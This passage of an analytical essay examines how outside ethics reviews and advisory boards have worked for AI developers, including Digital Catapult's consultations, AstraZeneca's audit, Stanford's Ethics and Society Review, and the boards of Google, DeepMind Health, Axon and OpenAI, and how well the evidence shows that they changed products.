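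The board also can't work out what applicants think by reasoning about it. Mintz-Woo thinks that finding out what the public thinks is a job for social scientists, and that philosophers are more useful for explaining what each position implies, so that members of the public can do the final weighing. The political theorist Avner de Shalit instead wants philosophers to talk to ordinary citizens, on a bus for instance, and take their views into account when working out a theory. Mintz-Woo objects that the philosopher can then discard whatever she dislikes, and that the citizens gave their views before hearing arguments that might have strengthened them.

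On this approach, a board would show applicants how equal error rates and equal shortlists would each change the numbers before asking what they want, rather than simply asking whether they want "fair" software. But Mintz-Woo is writing about how individuals form their beliefs, not how a group should make a decision. If 60% of applicants prefer equal error rates after hearing the arguments, somebody still has to decide what the other 40% are owed.

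Participation adds knowledge that experts may lack, such as how a career break looks on a CV and why someone might not want to explain it. It can also change which questions get asked. ASBH would let patients and families request a consultation, and would not let the doctor in charge veto the request. An equivalent for AI would let rejected applicants bring a problem to the board without going through the founders. That would probably help them more than attending a workshop whose agenda the company had set.

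But someone has to choose the participants. Morley and colleagues note that where society has no consensus on how to apply a principle, the answer depends on whose views are collected and how. A panel of rejected applicants might condemn software that a panel of successful ones would like. Many people have no settled view on such questions, which Mintz-Woo thinks is entirely reasonable. Discourse ethics calls for a real conversation with those affected, but a dozen participants cannot bind thousands of other people to their conclusions.

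Formal meetings take considerable time and money for a small company. ASBH warns that they are hard to arrange, can delay a consultation, take up many people's time, and don't suit participants who dislike speaking in front of a group. If twelve applicants and two board members met for three two-hour sessions, the meetings would take 84 person-hours, not including the work of recruiting and paying the applicants and writing up what they said. A survey would be cheaper and could reach more people, but respondents could not question the founders or hear each other's reasons. For a low-risk product, interviewing a few people and providing a complaints process that works may be enough.

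A reviewer of the hiring software may reasonably claim to know the main arguments about fair selection, to have checked what the founders' definition implies, and to have found an option that fails on any view the founders could defend. She may report what applicants told her if she also says how many she asked and how she found them. On the remaining choice, she could state how uneven the shortlist was under equal error rates, give the best arguments for and against accepting that, and record that the founders accepted it. She has no good grounds for certifying that they chose correctly or for saying that applicants agreed.

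## What happens in a review, and does it change products?

Digital Catapult published enough about its ethics service for an outsider to follow a review from the first meeting to the last. Its accelerator, the Machine Intelligence Garage, gave young AI companies computing power and help with business and investment. In July 2018 the centre added an ethics committee, which it described as independent (Digital Catapult, 2018). A steering board led by Luciano Floridi advised on strategy. Its early members included a High Court judge and the executive director of the Royal Statistical Society. A separate advisory group met the start-ups. In April 2020 it had five members, including a law professor, a researcher on global catastrophic risks and a product manager at Amnesty International. A month later, when more than 80 companies had joined the accelerator, the centre announced six more advisers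 to keep up with demand (Digital Catapult, 2020).

### The consultation

The advisers worked from Digital Catapult's *Ethics Framework*, which has 79 questions, a few of them repeated, under seven headings: the benefits of the product, its risks, responsible use of data, trustworthiness, diversity and inclusion, clear communication, and the business model. Founders have to consider who might misuse the product and which customers they would turn away. They also have to say whether people can remove themselves from a dataset and from any model trained on it, whether the company fairly paid any workers who labelled images for it, and what would happen to the data if another company bought the start-up.

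Digital Catapult preferred questions to principles because asking a question does not assume one correct answer. It said the framework imposed no value judgements, so the advisers were offering something close to weak moral expertise. But the framework is not quite that neutral. In it, Digital Catapult tells applicants it will favour companies that actively seek diversity, and any list of 79 questions reflects somebody's view of what matters.

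Starting with the accelerator's sixth intake, in 2018, each start-up had a consultation with two advisers when it joined. The advisers explained that they were not there to judge the company or remove it from the programme. Founders knew the framework, so they could tell what the conversation would cover, and it usually ended with concrete steps for the company to take. Digital Catapult then wrote up the points raised, without names and grouped by theme.

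Start-ups could also attend a one-day workshop, where founders discussed real cases with each other. A few went on to a "deep dive" lasting about a year. In the first three months, the company and its advisers held half-day workshops and agreed on a roadmap with milestones. They then met every quarter to check the company's progress, and spent the last couple of months drawing conclusions and writing a case study.

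### Issues that kept coming up

Digital Catapult's *Lessons in practical AI ethics* (2020) covers more than 35 consultations, two completed deep dives and six that were under way. Founders spoke confidently about the benefits of their products but were less thorough about data. Many equated responsible use of data with complying with the GDPR, the European data-protection law. Some said they complied and others said they held no personal data, and both groups thought there was nothing more to discuss. The advisers had to keep returning to the subject, because data that raises no privacy problem can still be out of date, biased or wrong for the job.

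Surveillance came up whenever a product was meant for workplaces. At one factory, when a manager added workers to an application, the software notified them and requested their consent. Digital Catapult pointed out that a worker may not feel able to refuse her employer. An outsider can be useful here because the feature works as designed, so no software test would reveal the problem.

Founders also worried that criminals or violent groups would use their products, or that customers would use them in fields they were not built for. Several did not want to sell to particular industries, and the advisers recommended that they publish this as company policy. A start-up can publish a policy quickly, but keeping to it is harder. Founders were already concerned about keeping their values once investors came in, and the advisers asked what would happen if a company with different values bought the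 business.

In another case, an app store had approved a start-up's product for teenagers, and the company had made sure it did not promote drinking, smoking or gambling. The advisers treated these checks as a first step and also discussed whether a company should use AI to promote even harmless-looking products to teenagers.

Founders often asked for a checklist, but the advisers refused to provide one because they thought it would encourage companies to do the minimum needed for a stamp of approval. The request was still reasonable, because a team of five cannot work through 79 questions at once. Companies told Digital Catapult that they needed help deciding which issues came first and who should deal with each, and suggested drop-in sessions for problems that arose later.

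The committee decided to remain advisory rather than rule on each company's application. It argued that founders speak more openly to people who won't pass or fail them. This is plausible, but Digital Catapult had no stricter version of the service for comparison.

### From a good meeting to less harm

A review can have an effect at one stage and none at the next. The founders of the hiring software might enjoy their meeting and recommend it to friends, which is reported satisfaction. They might decide to train the software on skills instead of past hiring decisions, which is a changed plan. If they release software that works that way, the review has changed a product. It has reduced harm only if fewer good applicants miss out on interviews as a result. Developers drop plans when money runs short, and a changed product may treat people no better.

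Digital Catapult's 2020 report describes satisfaction in general terms, without figures. It says that consultations led to planned steps and that positive effects were already visible, but does not give the number of companies that changed anything. Some start-ups had turned down projects they considered unfair, but apparently before they met the advisers.

The provider wrote this evaluation of its own service, and the committee's chairman wrote the foreword. The evaluation had no comparison group, although companies in the first five intakes had been through the same accelerator without an ethics consultation. Digital Catapult could have asked these companies and those that had a consultation what they had changed in their first year. The comparison would have been rough, because interest in AI ethics was growing anyway, but better than none.

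### One company's year

Digital Catapult's *Unveiling the commercial value of the responsible use of AI* (2021) describes a deep dive with Loomi, a company of about ten people. Loomi was building a virtual assistant that went through a user's email and news and picked out what mattered. The adviser's roadmap had five milestones:

- **Within a month:** write clear policies on users' information before the test version goes live, explain on-screen terms such as "metadata", and train staff in data protection, including what to do if they come across signs of a crime.
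- **Within the next quarter:** document the datasets, and think through the consequences of the product for different groups.
- **Before a launch or a change of business model:** hold a workshop with outsiders, plan for what happens to users and their data if the company fails, and find evidence for marketing claims.
- **Every six months:** repeat the ethics review.
- **Within a year:** consider inviting academic researchers to study the product's benefits, risks and possible bias.

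Loomi changed its product to let users click on a recommendation to find out why they were seeing it. The company also limited which employees could see which parts of its database, and it extracted the relevant information from emails without storing the full text. When the team looked harder at its training data, it found a bias toward corporate and financial jargon, because the prototype had learned from the emails of about 150 people at Enron, the failed energy company. Loomi concluded that it needed more informal and personal writing.

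Digital Catapult reports that the accuracy of Loomi's model rose from 60–70% to 98%. It also reports "an increased 45% conversion rate" of website visitors into customers, which could mean a rise of 45% or a rise to 45%. Loomi's founder rated the service ten out of ten and said it had helped most with product development and answering investors' questions.

Digital Catapult admits it is difficult to attribute the new customers to better communication alone, although Loomi said this was its biggest change at the time. Loomi was also working with researchers at Brunel University on how to explain its algorithms, and a start-up would probably improve its product over a year with or without an ethicist. The rise in accuracy came with a more sophisticated way of organising knowledge, which Loomi had good commercial reasons to build anyway. Loomi was committed to ethics before the review began,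 and it was still working on some of the milestones when the case study came out.

The case study does report changes to products, but only on the word of the company and its adviser. The results it gives, accuracy and sales, measure how Loomi benefited. Nobody checked whether its users suffered fewer privacy breaches, or whether the assistant now worked as well for a nurse as for a banker.

### Digital Catapult changes its mind

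Digital Catapult was less enthusiastic about its consultations in a later case study on the British government's website, *Ethics upskilling and tool development for startups*. It wrote that without continuing support the consultations "only create limited change". Most of the time went on finding out what the start-up did, and the advisers discussed problems without giving guidance on how to solve them. Digital Catapult gave no figures to support this judgement either. The judgement is more believable than the praise of 2020, because organisations seldom play down their own work, but Digital Catapult was also explaining why it had adopted a new approach, which gave it some reason to criticise the old one.

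The new approach gave start-ups more practical help but less outside review. It consisted of workshops on one subject at a time, each with a tool to use afterwards, and sessions in which start-ups advised each other. A company began with an "ethics MOT", named after Britain's annual roadworthiness test for cars, to choose its priorities. It could also fill in a questionnaire that generated a label showing the state of its data ethics. The centre had said in 2020 it did not want to brand companies as ethical, but the label comes close to doing so. Much of the new programme was self-assessment, and Digital Catapult acknowledged that it depended on participants taking the tools seriously.

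The 2021 survey and interviews by Morley and colleagues help explain the change. The researchers recruited some interviewees through the Machine Intelligence Garage, but they asked what people who build AI wanted, not what the consultations had achieved. Only 6% of survey respondents had used an external ethics audit. The gap between what people had used and what they thought would be useful was widest for practical resources. For example, 13% had used ethical design specifications and 28% thought they would be useful, while the figures for codes of conduct were about 20% and 24%. A single meeting with two advisers does not provide the kind of help one interviewee wanted. This person said ethics was too much of a burden as an extra task, and would be less of one if project-management software prompted teams with the right question at the right stage.

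Digital Catapult announced in *De-risking AI adoption and forging a vital support network for early-stage founders* that the accelerator had ended after six years, and it says the programme helped over 100 start-ups. The ethics committee ran as part of the accelerator, and it is unclear whether the committee has advised anyone since. Digital Catapult still works on the subject, and in February 2025 it published a paper for the Innovate UK BridgeAI programme on putting responsible AI into practice.

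### An ethics audit at AstraZeneca

Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, describe a review at a much larger company, which they observed but did not carry out. They followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an ethics audit in late 2021, joining weekly meetings, reading working documents and interviewing 18 people. AstraZeneca uses AI to look for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. The auditor was a large professional services firm that the researchers cannot name because of a non-disclosure agreement.

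The auditors judged AstraZeneca against its own five principles, published in November 2020, which included fairness and accountability. They looked at the company's overall arrangements for governing AI and then more closely at selected projects, interviewing staff and reading documents. They preferred open questions to a yes-or-no list, and asked for instance what evidence would show that a system was fair. They did not test any AI system or inspect its code or data. One employee complained that the discussion was only about assumptions and documentation, and could not see what this had to do with AI.

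The auditors also had to rely on the company to choose the projects, because AstraZeneca had no complete list of its AI systems. This was partly because its staff disagreed about what AI was. One manager said their team did no AI, only large-scale analysis with standard statistics. AstraZeneca responded with examples, explaining that its rules covered an automated test that sorted patients into clinical trial groups but not a routine statistical test. The examples were sensible, but they did not produce a list, and a department with an embarrassing project could in principle have offered the auditors another project instead.

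Systems from suppliers were even harder to check. When the auditors asked about the data behind one of them, an employee reported trying and failing to get it from the supplier. Mökander and Floridi warn that a company that applies its standards only to systems it builds itself may end up sending its riskiest projects to outside partners.

The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, the equivalent of three to four people working full time. Mökander and Floridi call this relatively light-touch. A start-up with five employees would have to stop all other work for ten weeks to spend as many hours.

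Some of the clearest effects came before the auditors had found anything. Knowing that an audit was coming, managers talked to their teams about the principles, and departments set up procedures to show that they were following them. Several people worried that the preparations were getting too much attention, and one felt the need to remind colleagues that the aim was to do the right thing, not to get ready for an audit. One employee said that questions from outside the project had raised new points to consider in developing an AI system, but those questions came from AstraZeneca's own AI ethics team.

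The study shows that an audit can change how a company organises itself. Mökander and Floridi say they did not try to measure its effects on the AI systems. They had no similar unaudited company for comparison, and AstraZeneca might have adopted the new procedures anyway, since it had spent a year introducing its principles. The researchers acknowledge that AstraZeneca's funding could create pressure for positive findings, though they reported several things the company might have preferred to keep quiet.

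### When funding depends on the review

Stanford University has a review that researchers cannot simply ignore. The evidence about it includes survey figures, but it comes from research ethics rather than from companies. The review is also only partly external, because the reviewers belong to the same university as the people they review.

American universities have institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects. Under federal rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, and a project that trains an algorithm on existing data may not need their approval. Stanford created its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover risks to society. Researchers who win a grant from Stanford's AI institute receive the money only after completing the review.

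In the system that Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) set up and describe in *ESR*, applicants attach a statement of risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also say what principles should govern such risks and how their design follows them. The organisers added this requirement after early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. At least two panel members read each proposal that the institute wants to fund, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects. All applicants receive comments, and some have to reply before the panel will support them. The panel can recommend against a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

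One team from medicine and electrical engineering proposed a way to sense stress at work. The team recognised that oppressive employers or governments could use this for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the researchers replied with a plan to protect their own data, which did not address how the technology might be used once it was sold. (Digital Catapult's founders had similarly answered questions about responsibility by mentioning the GDPR.) After further discussion, the team agreed to explain the privacy features and their importance in every paper it published, and the panel accepted this. This was only a small change to the plan, because an employer can buy a stress sensor without reading the papers.

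A project on AI tutors changed more. The panel feared that software rewarded for keeping students engaged would focus on those easiest to engage and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. It also asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers. The researchers committed to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present, testing it with diverse groups, and consulting experts on educational equity.

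In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to reply, and eventually supported all 41. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 small projects, and 23 answered. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Among those the panel had asked to reply, 67% said it had influenced their design.

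These figures need some caution. If the review had no influence on the 12 projects whose leaders did not answer, the share falls to about 38%. Nobody recorded the researchers' plans or attitudes beforehand, and a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. "Influenced" could mean anything from adding a sentence to changing the method.

For the overall figure to reach 58%, about half of the researchers who did not have to reply must also have reported an influence. The groups are so small that two or three answers could account for the difference between them. Much of the effect may therefore come from writing the statement and reading the first comments, which is the least expensive part of the process. A university may still need the panel, because applicants may write more carefully when they know that somebody will read the statement and can delay their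 funding.

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias was a concern in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60% and loss of privacy in 45%. Only 26% raised the exclusion of affected communities from the work. These percentages don't measure whether the risks people noticed were reduced, and the organisers gave no new figures on how many projects changed. They were recommending that the National Science Foundation, a large American public funder, adopt something similar.

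One reported case had wider consequences. Researchers developing a tool to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realised, with the help of examples in the application form, that somebody could use it to design poisons. They promised to monitor its use, and the panel encouraged them to do more. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel of their own accord. This led the panel to develop a framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

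### Ethicists who work with the team

An ethicist who works alongside a team does not have to spend most of a meeting learning what it does. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 70 ethics workshops that the researchers developed and ran with engineering teams at Google between 2019 and 2025. Teams discussed scenarios about the moral effects of technology and tried to see their work from other people's perspectives. The evidence concerns an in-house programme, and nearly all of the researchers worked or had worked at Google.

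Lange and colleagues wanted to know why some teams take such exercises seriously and others dismiss them. They concluded that engineers have to find the workshop credible, and that this depends on five things:

- whether the ethical questions bear on the team's actual work
- whether junior members and dissenters can speak
- whether engineers feel that the questions are theirs to answer
- whether the facilitators understand the technology
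- whether the exercise supports the project's goals

They list 24 ways workshops go wrong on these points. Digital Catapult's experience fits this account, because advisers who need most of a consultation to understand the company have little time left to help it.

The Google programme had no formal outcome measures, so we cannot tell from it how often a workshop changed a product. Teams took part voluntarily, and the teams that most needed a workshop may have stayed away. Lange and colleagues describe their list of failures as hypotheses that others should test.

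They also cite research that observed people more directly, though mostly in scientific laboratories rather than AI companies. In one method, a social scientist or humanities scholar joins a laboratory and regularly asks the scientists about decisions they are making. Studies of this method have documented changes in what scientists considered and did, and one found that even a short period could be enough to produce changes. Watching people at work gives better evidence than asking them months later whether a review influenced them. However, the person recording a change may also have been trying to bring it about.

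### How far the evidence goes

None of the main studies compared reviewed projects with similar ones that had no review, and none measured harm.

| Evidence | Satisfaction | Changed plans | Changed products | Reduced harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Catapult, over 35 consultations | Reported without figures | Reported without a count | No count | Not measured |
| Digital Catapult, deep dive with Loomi | Founder gave it 10 out of 10 | Roadmap with five milestones | Several, by the company's and provider's account | Not measured |
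| Mökander and Floridi, AstraZeneca audit | Mixed comments | New procedures before the audit | Not measured | Not measured |
| Bernstein and colleagues, Stanford's first year | All respondents would do it again | 58% of respondents reported an influence | Not measured | Not measured |
| Lange and colleagues, Google workshops | Facilitators' observations | No count | Not measured | Not measured |

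Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Stanford planned to look at each project again when researchers submitted their annual grant reports. It could use those reports to publish the share of promises that researchers kept, such as the tutoring team's promise to test its software with diverse groups. This would provide evidence on whether reviews change products as well as plans.

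Measuring whether reviews reduce harm would require comparing reviewed products with similar unreviewed ones. Suppose 40 start-ups making hiring software wanted a year of ethics advice, and a service with room for 20 chose among them by lottery. After a year, testers who did not know which companies had received the advice could run the same set of CVs through all 40 products and count how many suitable applicants each one rejected. If the reviewed products rejected fewer, the advice would be the likely reason.

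A trial like this would suit hiring software better than many other products, because its mistakes are common and easy to count. It would help little with the toxicity tool, where the harm to prevent is a rare catastrophe that may never happen, with or without a review. For such a product, a study could at most check whether the developer put the promised safeguards in place and whether they withstand determined attempts to bypass them.

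## What happens when an outside board disagrees with the company?

Stanford's panel supported all 41 projects in its first year, and Digital Catapult's advisers told founders they were not there to judge them. Neither example reveals much about how a developer responds to a firm objection when it wants to go ahead anyway. The boards that Google, DeepMind, Axon and OpenAI set up are more informative, although none of them had the power to stop a product.

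### Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. On 26 March 2019 it announced an outside council to advise on the hardest questions the principles raised. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) gave face recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples. The eight members included an economist who studies privacy, a former US deputy secretary of state, the head of a company working on automation for the energy and defence industries, and Luciano Floridi.

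Members of Google's council were unpaid, and their advice was not binding. The council was to meet four times in 2019, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, said he wanted to see what agenda the members would set, according to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*. He did not say which documents, data or unreleased products they could see, and four meetings would have left little time to study any.

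The dispute that followed was over the membership of Kay Coles James, then president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 1 April, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*, Google employees circulated a petition for her removal, citing her comments about transgender people and immigration. Nearly 2,500 employees signed it, according to MIT Technology Review. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy economist, had already resigned on 30 March, saying the council was not the right place for him to do this work.

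Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. In a note added to the original announcement, the company wrote that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

The council gave no advice, so nobody can say whether Google would have followed it, but the case is better evidence about how members are appointed. Google chose all eight members itself and announced them as a finished list, so employees who objected to one of them had no procedure for doing so and went public instead. Google could have replaced that member, or defended the choice on the grounds that it had promised a range of perspectives. It found it easier to drop the council, which suggests that it had not come to depend on the council for anything.

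### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, started a health unit in 2016 and appointed nine independent reviewers to watch over it. The unit's main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to signs of acute kidney injury using a standard National Health Service formula, without AI. To test it, the Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind the identifiable records of 1.6 million patients. The reviewers chose their own subjects, and their only duty was to publish an annual report.

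The reviewers on DeepMind Health's panel were at first unpaid, "as a marker of independence" (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). DeepMind gave them a budget of £50,000 for a secretariat and outside experts, and agreed to raise it when they spent £59,315. The reviewers soon decided that unpaid work was unsustainable, especially for members whose employers would not donate their time. By the following year, they had agreed with DeepMind that each reviewer would receive £6,157 a year.

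The panel had unusually good access. Its members signed no non-disclosure agreements, could speak to the press whenever they liked, and could hire experts without DeepMind's approval. They read the hospital contracts in full. They also sent a security firm into the data centre and published its findings of ten minor weaknesses and one of medium severity. Julian Huppert, the former MP who chaired the panel, later asked Microsoft's health business whether it would accept a published audit of this kind. By his account, it answered that it didn't need one because it knew its software was secure.

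The panel was less independent in other ways. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had picked its members. Under terms agreed in 2018, the panel's chair and a company representative would nominate new members, but a DeepMind executive would make the final decision. The reviewers were free to speak because they had signed no confidentiality agreements, but Huppert explains in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that DeepMind therefore could not tell them what was happening at Alphabet, the parent company of both DeepMind and Google.

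The reviewers largely sided with DeepMind on the most damaging charge. Their lawyer concluded that DeepMind had only processed the patient records on behalf of the Royal Free hospital and had not broken its contract. The reviewers chose the lawyer themselves, and Britain's Information Commissioner also held the Royal Free responsible for the breach of data-protection law, which makes the opinion more credible even though DeepMind paid for it. A more awkward criticism came from Quartz, which reported that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data.

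The reviewers disagreed with DeepMind more over its ties to Google. In 2017 they complained that it had done too little to explain these ties to the public, and a year later they found the lack of explanation just as obvious. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) also asked what would happen if Alphabet ordered DeepMind Health to break a promise, or if a new chief executive dropped one. The law would still apply, but much of what the reviewers had praised went beyond legal requirements. They recommended that DeepMind Health find ways to make its voluntary commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

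In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) promised further work on the business model, user testing and public engagement, but did not take up that recommendation. Five months later, on 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that it was transferring the health unit to Google. The reviewers had correctly identified the weakness in their own position but could do nothing about it. Research Professional News reported that the move ended the panel, and Huppert writes that neither team that inherited the work has used an equivalent.

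The reviewers did change some of the unit's practices before then. DeepMind continued to publish its hospital contracts, as they had recommended. It also set up a group of patients and carers to advise on its work, and the reviewers called public engagement the area that had changed most since their first report. They may have been too generous about security. In 2018 they wrote that DeepMind had dealt with the weaknesses and didn't need another audit that year, but several of the fixes in DeepMind's reply were only planned.

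Huppert calls the results "a mixed bag". He thinks the panel improved how the unit operated but failed to show the public that the unit was trustworthy. He attributes this partly to journalists, who were used to companies cleaning up such reports before release and so read the panel's criticisms as hints of something worse. He also asks why the public should have accepted nine people chosen by the company as its representatives.

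### Axon's AI ethics board

Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police, had an AI ethics board of twelve members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The company had committed to consulting the board but could reject its advice. Members could see products that Axon was only considering, and they could tell the public and lawmakers about them. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) is the fullest account of the board by people who sat on it, but it does not say what, if anything, they were paid.

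For several years, this arrangement worked fairly well. The board's first report, in 2019, found face recognition too unreliable for body cameras. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, agreed that the technology raised serious ethical concerns and had technical limitations, and Axon kept it off its cameras. The members also credit the board with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. Axon rejected their advice on other occasions. The advice on face recognition was probably easier to accept than most, because a camera that misidentifies people is also a bad product.

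Axon's ethics board broke with the company over Taser-armed drones. The board had spent more than a year considering a proposal to let police use them only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small pilot and set out the controls it would want if Axon went ahead. On 2 June, less than ten days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a far larger plan to install the drones in schools and other public places, alongside surveillance cameras and AI that would help trigger them. The board had never considered this use. Barry Friedman, a former chair, said he had begged Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

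After private appeals failed, the board criticised the plan publicly. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported Smith's reply that he was pressing ahead because the drones could save lives. On 6 June nine of the twelve members resigned, and Axon halted the project the same day. At least one of the nine must have voted for the pilot, since only eight had voted against it. That member evidently thought a limited drone was worth testing but could not accept what Axon did next.

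The halt was temporary. In April 2023 Axon said it saw opportunities to explore robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. As of that September, it had not put a Taser drone on sale. It had also replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which reviews a limited number of products a year. Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led it and that it had published no reports on the company's website. The old board's reports were no longer on the site either.

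Axon also returned to face recognition. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, became the first in the world to test it on Axon's cameras, with up to 50 officers, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) explains that the software compared the faces of people near officers with a list of 6,341 people the police had already flagged, but did not show officers the results. Friedman told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Sentinel Colorado, that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny.

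The trial does not necessarily contradict the 2019 advice, because an objection that a technology is inaccurate weakens as the technology improves. But somebody has to judge whether it has improved enough. The outsiders who once did this for Axon, with access to its plans and freedom to publish, had left three and a half years before the trial. When Axon (2026) announced its next camera in October 2026, it did not list face recognition among the features. It did advertise 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, partly to run tools that Axon has yet to develop.

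### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI announced its council on 14 October 2025, with eight members who study subjects such as child development, mental health and how people relate to technology. Their role is to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy AI use at different ages. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) leaves decisions with the company: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". By June 2026 the page listed six members and gave no reason for the change.

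The announcement does not mention pay. It promises regular check-ins, recurring meetings and contact with the teams the members advise, but not access to internal data or the right to publish. OpenAI had already consulted some of the members informally about parental controls, and says their comments affected the tone of the messages that tell parents when a teenager may be in distress.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. His staff had no warning. In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode", and the members opposed it unanimously, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the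 age checks. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

The concern about minors had some basis in data, since OpenAI's software at one point misclassified about 12% of them as adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate across all of them would have let in about 12 million. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

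In early March, before the Journal reported the council's opposition, OpenAI postponed the launch, saying it wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users. By 26 March it had shelved adult mode indefinitely and said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Public reports show no launch by early December 2026. OpenAI's main release for younger users that year was a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with extra protections, which it introduced in August while facing lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people, as described in ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

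The Financial Times found, and The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports, that employees and investors had also objected. The age checks were not working well enough either, so the halt was not clearly a victory for the council. The council may still have mattered, because emotional attachment, which OpenAI now wanted to study, was one of the two dangers its members had raised. But they had raised it in January, and OpenAI kept working on the feature until other pressures had built up.

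### What advice, resignation and publicity achieved

Quiet advice worked best when the company had not yet committed itself. Axon had not promised anyone face recognition when its board advised against it, and DeepMind lost little by publishing contracts or listening to patients. But the chief executives of Axon and OpenAI, Rick Smith and Sam Altman, had already announced the drones and adult mode. Smith did not consult Axon's board first, and OpenAI consulted its advisers three months late. Following the advice after the announcements would have meant backing down publicly.

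Resignation had the fastest visible effect. Over a few days, Axon's board tried private pleading and public criticism. Smith resisted both, but gave way on the day three-quarters of the members resigned. The wider outcry probably contributed too. The number of resignations also seems to have mattered. When only Acquisti resigned from Google's council, the company kept it going for another five days and closed it only after the staff petition.

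Board members can resign in protest only once, and they lose their access when they do. Axon's former members published a critical report on the drones in January 2023, but as outsiders. If they had stayed, they might have reviewed the Edmonton trial before it began. They might also have lent their reputations to a company that had stopped listening, and become what critics call a symbolic ethics office, one advertised as effective but without power. The members could reasonably disagree about whether leaving or staying was worse, and three of the twelve did not sign the resignation statement. Outside members risk less by speaking out than employees, whom a company can dismiss for it.

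Whether the public learns of a disagreement depends on the terms reviewers accept at the start. DeepMind's reviewers could publish whatever they found. The public learned of the OpenAI council's view from a newspaper, about two months after the meeting. People can also cite published advice after the board that gave it is gone. In 2025, a critic of the Edmonton trial, quoted by Biometric Update, cited the Axon board's 2019 conclusion, although the board no longer existed and Axon had taken down the board's reports.

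None of these means of pressure protected the boards themselves. Google closed its council, Axon replaced its board with one led by an executive, and DeepMind's reorganisation ended its review panel after two and a half years, even though the reviewers had their own budget and complete freedom to speak. Even binding powers depend on the company's agreement. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, can overrule the company on individual posts only because Meta agreed to it. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, concluded that ethics needs law as a "backstop", since a company may drop ethical advice when it becomes expensive.

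### Why the cases in the news may mislead

Journalists write about boards when somebody resigns, leaks or gets fired, so the public record contains far more disputes than agreements. News coverage usually misses the best boards, which persuade a company to drop a product before the public has heard of it, and the worst, which approve everything or keep quiet when the company ignores their objections.

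Suppose 50 companies have outside boards, and each board makes ten recommendations a year. The companies follow 300 of the 500, quietly ignore 195, and clash publicly with their boards over the other five. Newspaper readers hear only about those five, and they would hear about the same five if the companies had followed only 50 recommendations and quietly ignored 445. Counting famous cases therefore cannot show how often companies follow their boards' advice, which is as much a problem for people who think ethics boards are useless as for those who defend them.

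Axon is a good example of how much public accounts can leave out. Somebody who had read only about the drones would think the board had failed. In their resignation statement, the members listed the social-media tool among the changes they had brought about, but we have mainly their word for the board's part in those changes. They had a reason to show that their years on the board had not been wasted, just as Axon had a reason to present the drone announcement as the start of a conversation.

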